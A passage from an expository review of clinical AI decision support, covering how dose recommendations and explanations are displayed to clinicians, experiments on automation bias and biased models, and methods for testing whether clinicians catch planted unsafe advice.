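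A treatment rule is especially likely to produce too many alerts because it gives a recommendation for every patient at every visit. If 80 of every 100 heart failure patients are already on the right dose, a tool that interrupts every visit will be unhelpful four times out of five. It could instead record "no change" without an alert and interrupt only when the dose should change or a result is dangerous. There is also good reason to avoid interrupting when options are nearly tied, which earlier sections found to be common. Cooley's experience also suggests that alerts should be selective and that each should come with a definite action.

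### Care pathways updated by AI

A tool also has to be updated as treatments change. OneOncology, an American network of cancer practices, updates its treatment pathways through expert groups that meet every quarter, according to *Real-Time Data to Drive Cancer Pathways* (Gallagher and Arrowsmith, 2026). New drugs can usually wait for the next meeting because months may pass between approval and sale, but a new use for a drug already on the market needs a faster update. Arrowsmith, an oncologist in the network, expects pathways could draw on live data within five years.

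AI could take over some of this work. *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Matches Expert Algorithms in Cancer* (November 2026) reported an evaluation in which AI updated decision pathways for pain, fatigue and depression in people with cancer. The AI's recommendations matched those of experts, and its errors were omissions rather than unsafe advice.

An omission can still make advice unsafe. If a pathway for pain recommends a suitable drug but leaves out the instruction to reduce the dose in kidney failure, it could harm a patient even though every sentence in it is true. In *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, lung specialists reviewed 45 errors by a language model that chose antibiotics for pneumonia. They judged 43 safe but not ideal and the other two potentially unsafe. In both unsafe cases, the model had not adequately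 accounted for liver or kidney function.

Agreement with experts is also a limited test of a new pathway, since the experts may have missed the same recent evidence. A hospital could use the AI's version as a draft, run the old and new pathways on past patients, and have clinicians review every case where the recommendation changes. *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* points out that a guideline-based system can show the rule and evidence behind each recommendation, which helps reviewers challenge it. But if the pathway omits a kidney check, the system has no rule or evidence to show for it, so reviewers also need a separate list of the checks each drug in the pathway requires.

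## What to show the clinician beside the recommendation

The heart failure tool recommends raising the patient's dose to 50 mg a day. Its developers still have to decide what else to put on the screen, and whether to recommend a dose at all. The table gives the main display options for this patient, with invented figures.

| Display | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | "Increase to 50 mg once daily" | Quick to read and carry out |
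| Set of near-equivalent actions | "25 mg or 50 mg" | Leaves room for side effects and the patient's wishes |
| Ranking | "1. 50 mg; 2. 25 mg; 3. stop" | Offers a fallback if the first choice is unsuitable |
| Expected outcomes | "Hospital admission within a year: 14% on 50 mg, 15% on 25 mg" | Shows how much the choice matters |
| Most influential inputs | "Kidney function, weight, potassium" | Lets the doctor check the basis of the advice |
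| Similar past patients | "Doctors raised the dose in 62 of 100 similar patients" | Allows comparison with real cases |
| Information only | "Potassium has risen from 4.6 to 4.8" | Prompts thought without steering it |

Most of the experiments on these displays concern sepsis, and many of them use the AI Clinician or a copy of it.

### Doses move, with or without reasons

Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients each. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw one of three things: what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's suggested doses, or those doses with a list of the most influential inputs. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each.

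The suggested doses clearly influenced the doctors. Fluid rates differed from those chosen without advice by 90 ml an hour on average when doctors saw the suggestion alone, and by 85 ml when they also saw the list of inputs. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kg per minute in both cases. Seeing other doctors' prescriptions had a smaller effect on fluid, 70 ml an hour, and it was not statistically significant. These figures count changes in either direction, so ordinary variation between doctors accounts for part of each. They also can't show whether treatment improved, because nobody knows the right doses for these patients.

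Adding the list of inputs made almost no difference. Doctors spent about as long on each patient with the list (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), so some may have barely read it. Or the suggestion alone may have already moved them as far as they were willing to go. On average they rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely, so a satisfaction survey would have been a poor guide to what the explanations did.

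Doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the suggested dose was lower than they would usually give. They became more varied when it was higher, presumably because some doctors followed the suggestion and others refused.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, studied whether doctors look at explanations. They gave 19 intensive-care doctors eye-tracking glasses and had them treat a mannequin in a simulated ward. The doctors chose doses, saw a safe or unsafe recommendation, and could then change the doses. Each recommendation came with four explanations: examples from the training data, the difference in estimated value between treatments, predicted mortality, and the most influential inputs.

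The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew about 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. The investigators found no clear sign that doctors turned to the explanations when the advice was bad, but this is weak evidence that they didn't. Ninety-four is a quarter more than 75, and 19 doctors were too few to show whether a difference of that size was real. (The next section takes up how often doctors stopped unsafe advice, along with a 2026 experiment on 228 physicians.)

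The doctors' usefulness ratings were again a poor guide to how often they looked at an explanation. They rated the training examples lowest, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, but looked at them more than at any other explanation after adjustment for size on the screen. Long looks can mean interest or confusion, so eye tracking can't show whether an explanation helped.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

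A change in dose doesn't show how a doctor used the advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four patients from hospital records. The team had rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer data and chose moments when its advice differed from what clinicians had usually done. Participants treated the first patient without advice. For the next three, they saw in turn a plain-text recommendation, a recommendation with a chart of the inputs that influenced it, and a ranked list of five treatments, coloured by how often clinicians had chosen each one.

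With any of the three AI displays, participants chose the same changes to fluid and vasopressor that the model recommended about 42% of the time. Participants who had not seen the advice matched it 33% of the time. Compared with plain text, the chart of inputs raised ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale and its reported effect on confidence by 1.08 points, but participants did not follow the advice more often. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity with the tool may explain some of the higher ratings.

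In the recordings, participants responded to the advice in four ways. Seven ignored it throughout. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, depending on how sure they were of their own view, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The largest group, twelve participants, negotiated, for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, changing the amount, or agreeing to a vasopressor but waiting a couple of hours to see whether fluid worked first. One participant compared a suggested 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

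Accepting only part of a recommendation can be sensible clinical behaviour, but it weakens the evidence for the rule. The model estimates a separate value for each combination of fluid and vasopressor. A doctor who accepts only the recommended fluid gives a different combination, which the model may have rated badly, and the estimated value of the policy no longer applies. A tool could show the estimate for the combination the doctor is about to order.

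Eleven participants said they would want more bedside information, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, which shows whether extra fluid is likely to help. The model had none of these results. A display that names the test most likely to settle a disagreement might be more useful to these doctors than more reasons for the original advice, though the study did not try one.

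### Offering several acceptable treatments

Sivaraman's team added the ranked list because the rebuilt model often gave several treatments similar values. When treatments are that close, the order means little, and a tool can offer them as a set. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, worked out how to learn such sets for repeated decisions. If $V^*(s)$ is the value of the best possible policy for a patient in state $s$, and $\zeta$ is the share of that value the designers are willing to give up, the set is

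$$\pi(s)=\{a: Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)\}.$$

$Q^{\pi}$ is the value of giving treatment $a$ now if the doctor picks the worst treatment in the set at every later decision. It accounts for small losses that could build up, which a simpler method would miss by assuming that every later decision is the best possible. Under that method, a 5% margin at each of 13 decisions could leave a patient with only $0.95^{13}$, or about half, of the best possible value.

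Tang and colleagues applied their method to 20,940 patients with sepsis, using the AI Clinician's 750 states and a revised set of fluid doses. With $\zeta$ at 5%, half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment. By one evaluation method, the estimated value fell from 92.2 for the single best treatments to 89.7 for the sets. By another, it fell from 91.6 to 84.3. The clinicians' own treatment scored 73.1. These are off-policy estimates, so they share the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

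Some of the sets would puzzle a doctor because they include no treatment as an option alongside very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients are so ill that both options lead to similar outcomes, but confounding could produce the same pattern. In either case, showing both options doesn't help the doctor choose between them.

A proportional margin also allows a larger loss of survival for healthier patients. On the AI Clinician's scale of −100 to +100, and ignoring discounting, a patient with a 95% chance of survival has a value of 90. A 5% margin allows a loss of 4.5 points, which is 2.25 percentage points of survival. A patient with a 60% chance has a value of 20, so the same margin allows a loss of only half a percentage point. Tang and colleagues chose a proportional margin partly to protect sicker patients in this way. They found larger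 sets for healthier patients and attribute this to treatment mattering less, but it is also partly a result of the formula. Below a 50% chance of survival, the value is negative and the formula stops working. Doctors would find a margin easier to judge if developers set it as a limit on deaths, for example no more than five extra per 1,000 patients.

Tang and colleagues did not test the sets with clinicians. The closest evidence comes from Sivaraman's ranked list, and it is mixed. Several participants liked comparing the likely results of different treatments, and one called this the most convincing reason to change a decision. But participants rated cases about one point harder on the seven-point scale with the list than with no AI. This could mean that the list took more time and effort to use, or that participants were thinking more carefully.

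### What each piece of information does

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) treat a screen as a set of separate pieces of information, or reasoning cues, and ask how each affects a doctor's thinking. They built eight cues into seven screens for sepsis. The software finds the 100 most similar cases in past records and reports what was unusual about the new patient, what clinicians did in the similar cases, or how those patients fared. The researchers observed six care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 doctors training in intensive care to think aloud about four complicated cases, three of them with one of the screens.

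Naming a treatment on the screen made doctors much more likely to consider it. One patient had received a lot of fluid and needed more and more oxygen. Of the 19 doctors whose screens mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, 12 considered them and nine gave them. Only one of the six doctors without a screen considered them. Doctors may give little thought to treatments that a tool leaves out, so choosing which treatments to list is also a form of advice.

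Pointing out unusual facts also changed how doctors reasoned. One screen flagged an old heart-valve problem in a patient whose recent scan was normal. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for other signs of heart trouble, decided that the old problem had resolved, and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. But listing the features that the patient shared with similar cases had no visible influence. Of the cues shown, this list most resembles the usual list of influential inputs, which may help explain why such lists had so little effect in the 2023 experiments.

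Seeing what past clinicians had chosen could make doctors reconsider, especially when hardly anyone had done what they were planning. Differences in predicted outcome helped some doctors choose between two treatments they already had in mind. When the predicted outcomes looked the same, some felt free to follow their usual practice. A set of near-equivalent treatments is meant to give doctors this freedom, and their response suggests that showing a tie can be useful in itself.

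Doctors especially wanted figures from similar patients, which one doctor called "true data". These figures may be the most misleading information on the screen. The records are real, but confounding can make a helpful drug look harmful if doctors gave it mainly to the sicker of the 100 similar patients. A tool should show outcomes by treatment only if they come from a randomised trial or an analysis that accounts for confounding, and it should show which.

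As a safeguard, Sivaraman and colleagues' interactive screens did not recommend any treatment that fewer than ten of the 100 similar patients had received. This prevented advice based on a handful of cases, but one doctor complained that the screen "just never really provided an answer".

The study examined how cues influence reasoning and did not measure whether decisions improved. It had only five or six decisions for each combination of case and screen, so its counts are best treated as hypotheses to test.

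### Explanations beside a biased model

Developers often hope that explanations will help clinicians notice bad advice. The largest of these experiments to test this was reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. Each clinician assessed two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three of them from a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction.

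Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They might therefore have prevented more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse, but they did not come close to eliminating it.

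The faults were meant to be easy to see. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, with a heatmap that highlighted low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the model was using bone density, know that this has nothing to do with pneumonia, and decide to ignore the prediction. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to do this and was surprised when they didn't.

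Clinicians could find treatment advice harder to reject, because there is often no agreed right answer to compare it with. But the result may not carry over to a tool that displays potassium and kidney function, because a list of measurements differs from a heatmap.

Other experiments on explanations have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit, but the clinicians received only correct advice, so the experiment could not show whether explanations help people reject errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review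 published in 2026, describes a study that included both correct and incorrect advice, in which explanations improved overall performance. Another 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations often lowered trust in error-prone systems but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

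### Do explanations inform or reassure?

The dispute over explanations began before most of these results appeared, and the results have added to it. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that explanations can justify advice about an individual patient. A clinician who sees a highlighted area or a list of inputs has to guess whether the model used them sensibly, and tends to assume that it reasoned as a clinician would. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, call the result "ersatz understanding". Ghassemi does think explanations are useful for checking a system for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

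For example, one participant in Sivaraman's 2023 experiment rejected a recommendation because a low level of urea in the blood seemed a poor reason to start fluids instead of vasopressors. The participant had misread the chart, which showed only why the model had put the patient in a particular cluster, not why fluids were the best treatment for that cluster.

An explanation can also become more convincing but less accurate. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes software that recommends insulin doses and lists the factors behind them. Three specialists reviewed early explanations, and the engineers turned their objections into constraints. The program now searches for an explanation that matches the dosing model's behaviour, with a penalty for contradicting medical expectations. This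 makes the explanations easier to accept without changing the model. If the model had wrongly learned to reduce insulin as blood sugar rises, the penalty could favour an explanation that hid the mistake. It would be safer to send the specialists' objections to whoever maintains the dosing model.

With this tool, junior doctors chose doses more accurately, while senior doctors did little better than before. Both groups became more confident, which may have been justified for the juniors but is harder to defend for the seniors.

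In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answer the critics. They agree that explanations can be wrong and mislead people, but say the same is true of statistical tests, which researchers often misuse and nobody proposes to abandon. They think Ghassemi's objection applies mainly to images, because a highlighted group of pixels has no fixed meaning, whereas a doctor knows what a glucose reading is and can judge whether it should matter. They add that explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before an expensive trial, and allow doctors to report faults that only appear once a tool is in use.

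The point about images is fair, and it limits what Jabbour's result can prove about treatment rules. But clinicians who know what glucose means still need to know how the model used it, and Jeter and colleagues objected that the AI Clinician's list of variables left this out. The doctors in Nagendran's study also saw named measurements, and the list didn't change their doses. The case for giving explanations to developers and auditors is much stronger, and even the critics largely accept it. Auditors can compare explanations across thousands of patients, whereas a doctor has only a minute or two to consider the explanation for one patient.

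Doctors need some way to contest a recommendation. A reason gives them something specific to dispute, but this only works if it is the reason the tool actually used. A tool that runs a readable rule can show the calculation itself, so it doesn't need a second model to explain the first and possibly misrepresent it.

### A screen for the heart failure patient

None of these experiments showed that a particular display leads to better treatment, so developers have to decide what to show on weaker evidence. A specific dose is the easiest item to justify because doctors clearly respond to it, but that response is dangerous when the dose is wrong. A list of the inputs that most influenced the recommendation can't be relied on to stop doctors from following a wrong dose.

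For the heart failure patient, the tool can show the calculation below the order: "0.9 mg × 70 kg = 63 mg, rounded down to two tablets". It can also show the time of the potassium test and flag anything unusual, such as a large change in weight. Nobody has tested this exact layout, but it follows from the rule, and a doctor can check it in seconds. A doctor who saw "154 kg" in the calculation would have a good chance of noticing that someone had entered the weight in pounds.

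The tool can show more detail when the doctor clicks a button. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, one heart specialist wanted a short list of influential inputs by default and counterfactuals on request. Counterfactuals show how the output would change if the patient's measurements were different. For this patient, a useful one would be "If potassium were above 5.0, the dose would stay at 25 mg". The software can calculate this exactly from the rule, and the doctor can see how close the patient is to a different recommendation.

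If 25 mg and 50 mg had nearly equal expected outcomes, the screen should offer both and show the size of the difference. The doctor could then ask the patient whether she would rather avoid another dose increase. Such sets of options have a sound mathematical basis, but there is no direct evidence on how clinicians use them, so a developer should compare them with a single recommendation before relying on them. The comparison should include some sets that deliberately contain only bad options, since a doctor offered two bad options may be less likely to think of a third.

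## Testing whether clinicians use the advice well and catch its errors

A doctor who sees "154 kg" in the heart failure tool's calculation may notice the mistake, or may sign the order anyway. Developers can test which is more likely before the tool affects any patient. It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least effort, because a rule that fails it needs to be fixed before doctors give their time to the next one.

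| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| List the hazards and check the rule against them in past records | How often the rule recommends something on the list | Dangers missing from the list, or what clinicians would do with the advice |
| Observe and interview clinicians who use the tool | How clinicians read, adapt or ignore the advice | Whether their decisions improve |
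| Plant unsafe advice in realistic cases | How often clinicians catch errors of a known kind | How often the tool makes such errors, or how clinicians behave on a busy shift |
| Run the tool silently on live data | Missing inputs, software faults, and how often the advice differs from actual care | What would happen to patients if clinicians followed it |

### Checking the rule against known hazards

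Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, checked the AI Clinician for four hazards. Clinical experts chose these to cover giving too much or too little fluid, and too much or too little vasopressor. Two of the hazards are defined using central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether the patient needs more fluid. The team counted how often doctors had made each hazardous decision in 984,269 data points from intensive-care records, and how often the AI Clinician would have recommended it.

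| Hazard | Definition | Data points at risk | Doctors did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg, no vasopressor, at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Top vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | Pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid for a patient who probably needs it | Pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 54% |
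| Top fluid dose for a patient who already has too much | Pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres accumulated | 9,409 | 37% |

Doctors made 21,489 of these hazardous decisions, and the AI Clinician would have recommended 20,079. It did better than the doctors on every hazard except withholding fluid from patients who probably needed it, where the difference was not statistically significant.

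Some of the decisions labelled unsafe were probably sensible, so that comparison doesn't prove that the rule is safer than doctors. Doctors were more likely to leave very low blood pressure untreated when the patient was otherwise fairly well. The records also include some dying patients, and people with bleeding around the brain, whose blood pressure doctors sometimes raise on purpose. The list of hazards is also short, and omits giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs, which the team says a fully developed system should consider.

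The check did give the developers a specific problem to fix. They subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever the records showed one of the four decisions, then trained the rule again. The new version recommended such decisions 18,929 times, 12% fewer than the doctors made but only 6% fewer than the original AI Clinician recommended. The penalty reduced these recommendations without eliminating them, possibly because the rule still gives one recommendation per cluster, whatever a patient's own blood pressure. A fixed limit, like those in the heart failure tool, would block all of them, but the doctor would then need other advice.

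Festor and colleagues conclude that the rule became safer without losing much performance, because its estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90. If the scale still runs to 100 for survival, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died. Estimates that optimistic can't show how much the penalties reduced the rule's performance.

### Watching clinicians and asking them

Researchers can learn how clinicians use advice by watching them, but not by checking past records. In the 2023 think-aloud experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues found that many doctors accepted part of a recommendation and changed the rest. Recording only whether doctors followed the advice would have missed this. But the observers could not tell whether the changes were wise.

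Surveys are easier to arrange but reveal less about behaviour. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about AI advice of 57 clinicians at a hospital group in Atlanta, most of them in intensive care or emergency medicine. Three-quarters said they would trust the advice for a stable ward patient, 47% for a patient who was getting worse and 44% for a critically ill one. About 79% agreed that relying on AI too much puts patients at risk.

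The team also interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them mock alerts. Ten preferred an alert that let them opt in to the suggested change, and eight preferred one that did not mention AI. Developers should be wary of leaving out any mention of AI, because a clinician who doesn't know that a model produced the advice can't allow for the model's weaknesses. Each pair of alerts differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell which feature they liked.

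Five of the clinicians worked through a case of septic shock. They were more open to advice on complex decisions, such as which vasopressor to choose, than on routine ones, such as the first dose of fluid. This seems to conflict with the survey, in which clinicians trusted AI less for sicker patients. Clinicians may distrust AI more when the stakes are high but see little use for it when a protocol already covers the decision. None of them was making a real treatment decision, and the experiments below suggest that people sometimes follow advice they distrust.

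### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

Investigators have to plant errors to learn whether clinicians catch them. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, did this with 38 intensive-care doctors, including the 19 in the eye-tracking study. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, and could read the chart and the monitor and ask questions of a nurse played by a researcher.

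Each doctor chose doses before seeing the AI's recommendation and again after seeing it, then said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The investigators asked this separately because a doctor can prefer a different dose without thinking the recommended one is dangerous.

Each doctor received six recommendations, four safe and two unsafe, for a total of 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

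Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. This assumes the colleague would have rejected the advice, which is plausible for doses this extreme. But the higher figure also counts some requests that had nothing to do with spotting an error, since doctors wanted senior help in 40% of trials before seeing any recommendation. They wanted it in 57% of trials after seeing unsafe advice and in 36% after seeing safe advice.

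Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for doctors with at least five years' experience in intensive care. A tool that is safe for junior doctors when a consultant is nearby may not be safe at night when no consultant is free.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. There were only 38 such trials, so the true rate of such switches is very uncertain, but few experiments on AI advice include a colleague.

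### What these rates would mean for 1,000 recommendations

Suppose that a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% are unsafe. At the rates in the simulation, doctors would respond like this:

| Recommendations | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe | about 42 | about 8 |
| 950 safe | about 275 | about 675 |

The doctors' checks would reduce the unsafe share of the advice that reaches patients from 5% to 1.2%. If senior colleagues caught the extra errors implied by the 92% figure, about four unsafe recommendations would get through instead of eight. But nearly seven out of eight recommendations the doctors stopped would be safe. Discarding those does no harm if the doctors' own doses are just as good, but if the tool's safe doses are better on average, patients lose more than a quarter of the benefit.

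Doctors would probably catch fewer errors in practice. The investigators wrote all the advice themselves and made the unsafe doses extreme, which they acknowledge could inflate the stopping rate. The doctors had no time pressure, knew nobody had tested the tool in live use, and had committed to a dose before seeing the advice. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so anyone who noticed one had reason to look for another. A doctor who has seen 200 sensible recommendations in a row may check the next less carefully. Moderate errors, such as 50 mg of the heart failure drug when 25 mg is right, are also harder to spot than a massive overdose.

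Unsafe advice can also influence a doctor who rejects it. Doctors changed their prescription in 46% of all trials after seeing the recommendation. The team measured influence as how far a doctor's dose moved towards the recommended dose, as a share of the initial gap between the two. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. However, the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which offers some protection.

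### Poor advice in complex cases

A treatment can be a poor choice without being obviously dangerous. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested how doctors handle advice to use such a treatment. They used the model from the experiment on reasoning cues, this time to recommend the treatment with the lowest death rate among the 100 similar patients.

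The team first estimated the model's value in 6,928 patients whose data had not been used to train it. Overall, its recommendations scored significantly better than the doctors' treatment. Among patients with abnormal results in at least five of eight groups of measurements, they scored lower than the doctors' treatment. That difference could be due to chance, but the drop from the model's performance in other patients was statistically significant. The same happened when the plausible treatments for a patient differed widely. Doctors most want help with these two groups of patients, and the overall score did not show that the advice was weaker for them.

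The experiment used six complex cases based on real patients. Five experienced intensive-care doctors rated each of the 14 to 16 possible treatments for every case from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The team counted a treatment as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. 228 US critical care physicians each chose treatments for four to six of the cases, with AI advice for all but one. The team randomly assigned each physician to one of three displays: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

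| Display | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendations themselves and significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. However, no way of showing the advice was clearly better than giving no advice. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did nine points better than those with no advice, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and the evidence for it was weaker in the team's preplanned analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings.

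Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the result to what they call advice adaptation. The treatments formed a grid, with fluid choices along one side and vasopressor choices along the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who chose a treatment next to it on the grid made an optimal choice much more often than those who chose one further away. For a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53, physicians who saw a recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that made the vasopressor depend on her response to fluid. The model could not have recommended this plan because its list of treatments contained no conditional plans.

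The physicians' comments also suggest that advice can prompt a second look. One described spending longer on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me". Only seven physicians made such comments, though five were in the group that saw a single recommendation.

Adaptation may have worked partly because the best treatments for these six patients happened to lie close to the poor recommendations. If they had been on the far side of the grid, moving part of the way would have made decisions worse. The team would need many more than six cases to rule this out.

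The "options to consider" display is the closest test so far of the sets of acceptable treatments discussed in the previous section. It did not help, and some physicians disliked it. One found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". But the team chose the options for their low predicted death rates, without requiring them to be nearly equivalent, and many were poor. A set of nearly equivalent treatments might do better.

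### Automation bias

Other experiments have found clinicians much worse at resisting wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, traces the idea to aviation research. It also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

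A similar pilot study on chest X-rays, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, compared the same radiologists with and without AI. They missed 2.7% of abnormal cases without AI, but 20.7% to 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality.

Physicians may follow advice even when they think little of its source. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each case came with advice written by human experts, which was correct in six cases and wrong in two. The team told some participants that the advice came from AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Surveys of trust may therefore not predict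 how clinicians respond to advice.

About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice. About 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others got both right. These figures probably overstate the influence of the advice, because some physicians might have missed the diagnosis without it. Everyone received advice, so the experiment can't show how many. It is also hard to justify calling a physician "susceptible" on the basis of two X-rays.

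Biased advice can be harder to resist because each recommendation may look reasonable on its own. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about men in mental distress and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers varied the men's race and religion at random and trained a language model to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

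Without advice, participants showed no detectable bias. When the biased model recommended what to do, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, neither difference was detectable. The confidence intervals are wide, so flags may not remove the bias completely.

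### Why some doctors resisted and others did not

The timing of the advice probably matters. In the simulated ward, doctors chose a dose before they saw the recommendation. Gaube's participants saw the advice together with the X-ray, and Gaube and colleagues suggest that seeing both at once can lead people to look for evidence that supports the advice. Asking doctors for their own plan first is a simple safeguard, but it takes time, and busy doctors might enter anything to get past the screen. Timing can't explain everything, because the physicians in the October 2026 experiment also saw the advice before they decided.

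Some errors were also easier to see than others. An intensive-care doctor can recognise a massive overdose from the chart alone. Some of the X-rays in Gaube's study had abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where even specialists often miss them. Nobody looking at one call at a time could have seen the bias in the crisis-line experiment. Planting a few unsafe recommendations would not reveal that kind of bias in a treatment rule, so developers also need to compare its advice for similar patients from different groups.

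The range of possible answers also differs. A doctor choosing a dose can move a little towards the advice, which limits the damage if the advice is wrong. Someone choosing between the police and medical help can only accept or refuse the recommendation. Automation bias may therefore be a greater risk with tools that give yes-or-no advice, such as whether to start a drug, than with dosing tools.

The results are also less contradictory than they look, because the studies use different comparisons. The 56.3% in the October 2026 experiment is well above the 31.8% expected from physicians who always followed the advice. But studies of automation bias usually measure how advice changes what people would have done without it. By that measure, the advice strongly influenced physicians in this experiment too. They chose the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time when they saw the recommendation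 and 8.0% when they did not, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. When the model listed treatments to avoid, physicians also avoided good treatments that it wrongly listed as risky.

The two experiments give conflicting guidance on design. Adam and colleagues found that a less prescriptive display protected people from a biased model, while in the sepsis experiment the less prescriptive displays were no better than showing nothing. A flag for violence gives one fact about the person and leaves the decision open. A list of two or three treatments is still a recommendation, and doctors have the added work of choosing between them. Because "less prescriptive" covers such different designs, developers should test the display they intend to use.

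### When experts are the standard

The correct answer in the X-ray experiments was a fact about the patient, whereas the right treatment for sepsis is usually a matter of expert opinion. Festor and colleagues designed their unsafe doses to seem inappropriate to most clinicians and had other specialists confirm this, so the 83% partly measures how far doctors agree with one another. That is good enough for extreme overdoses, but it becomes a serious problem when a rule is meant to do better than experts.

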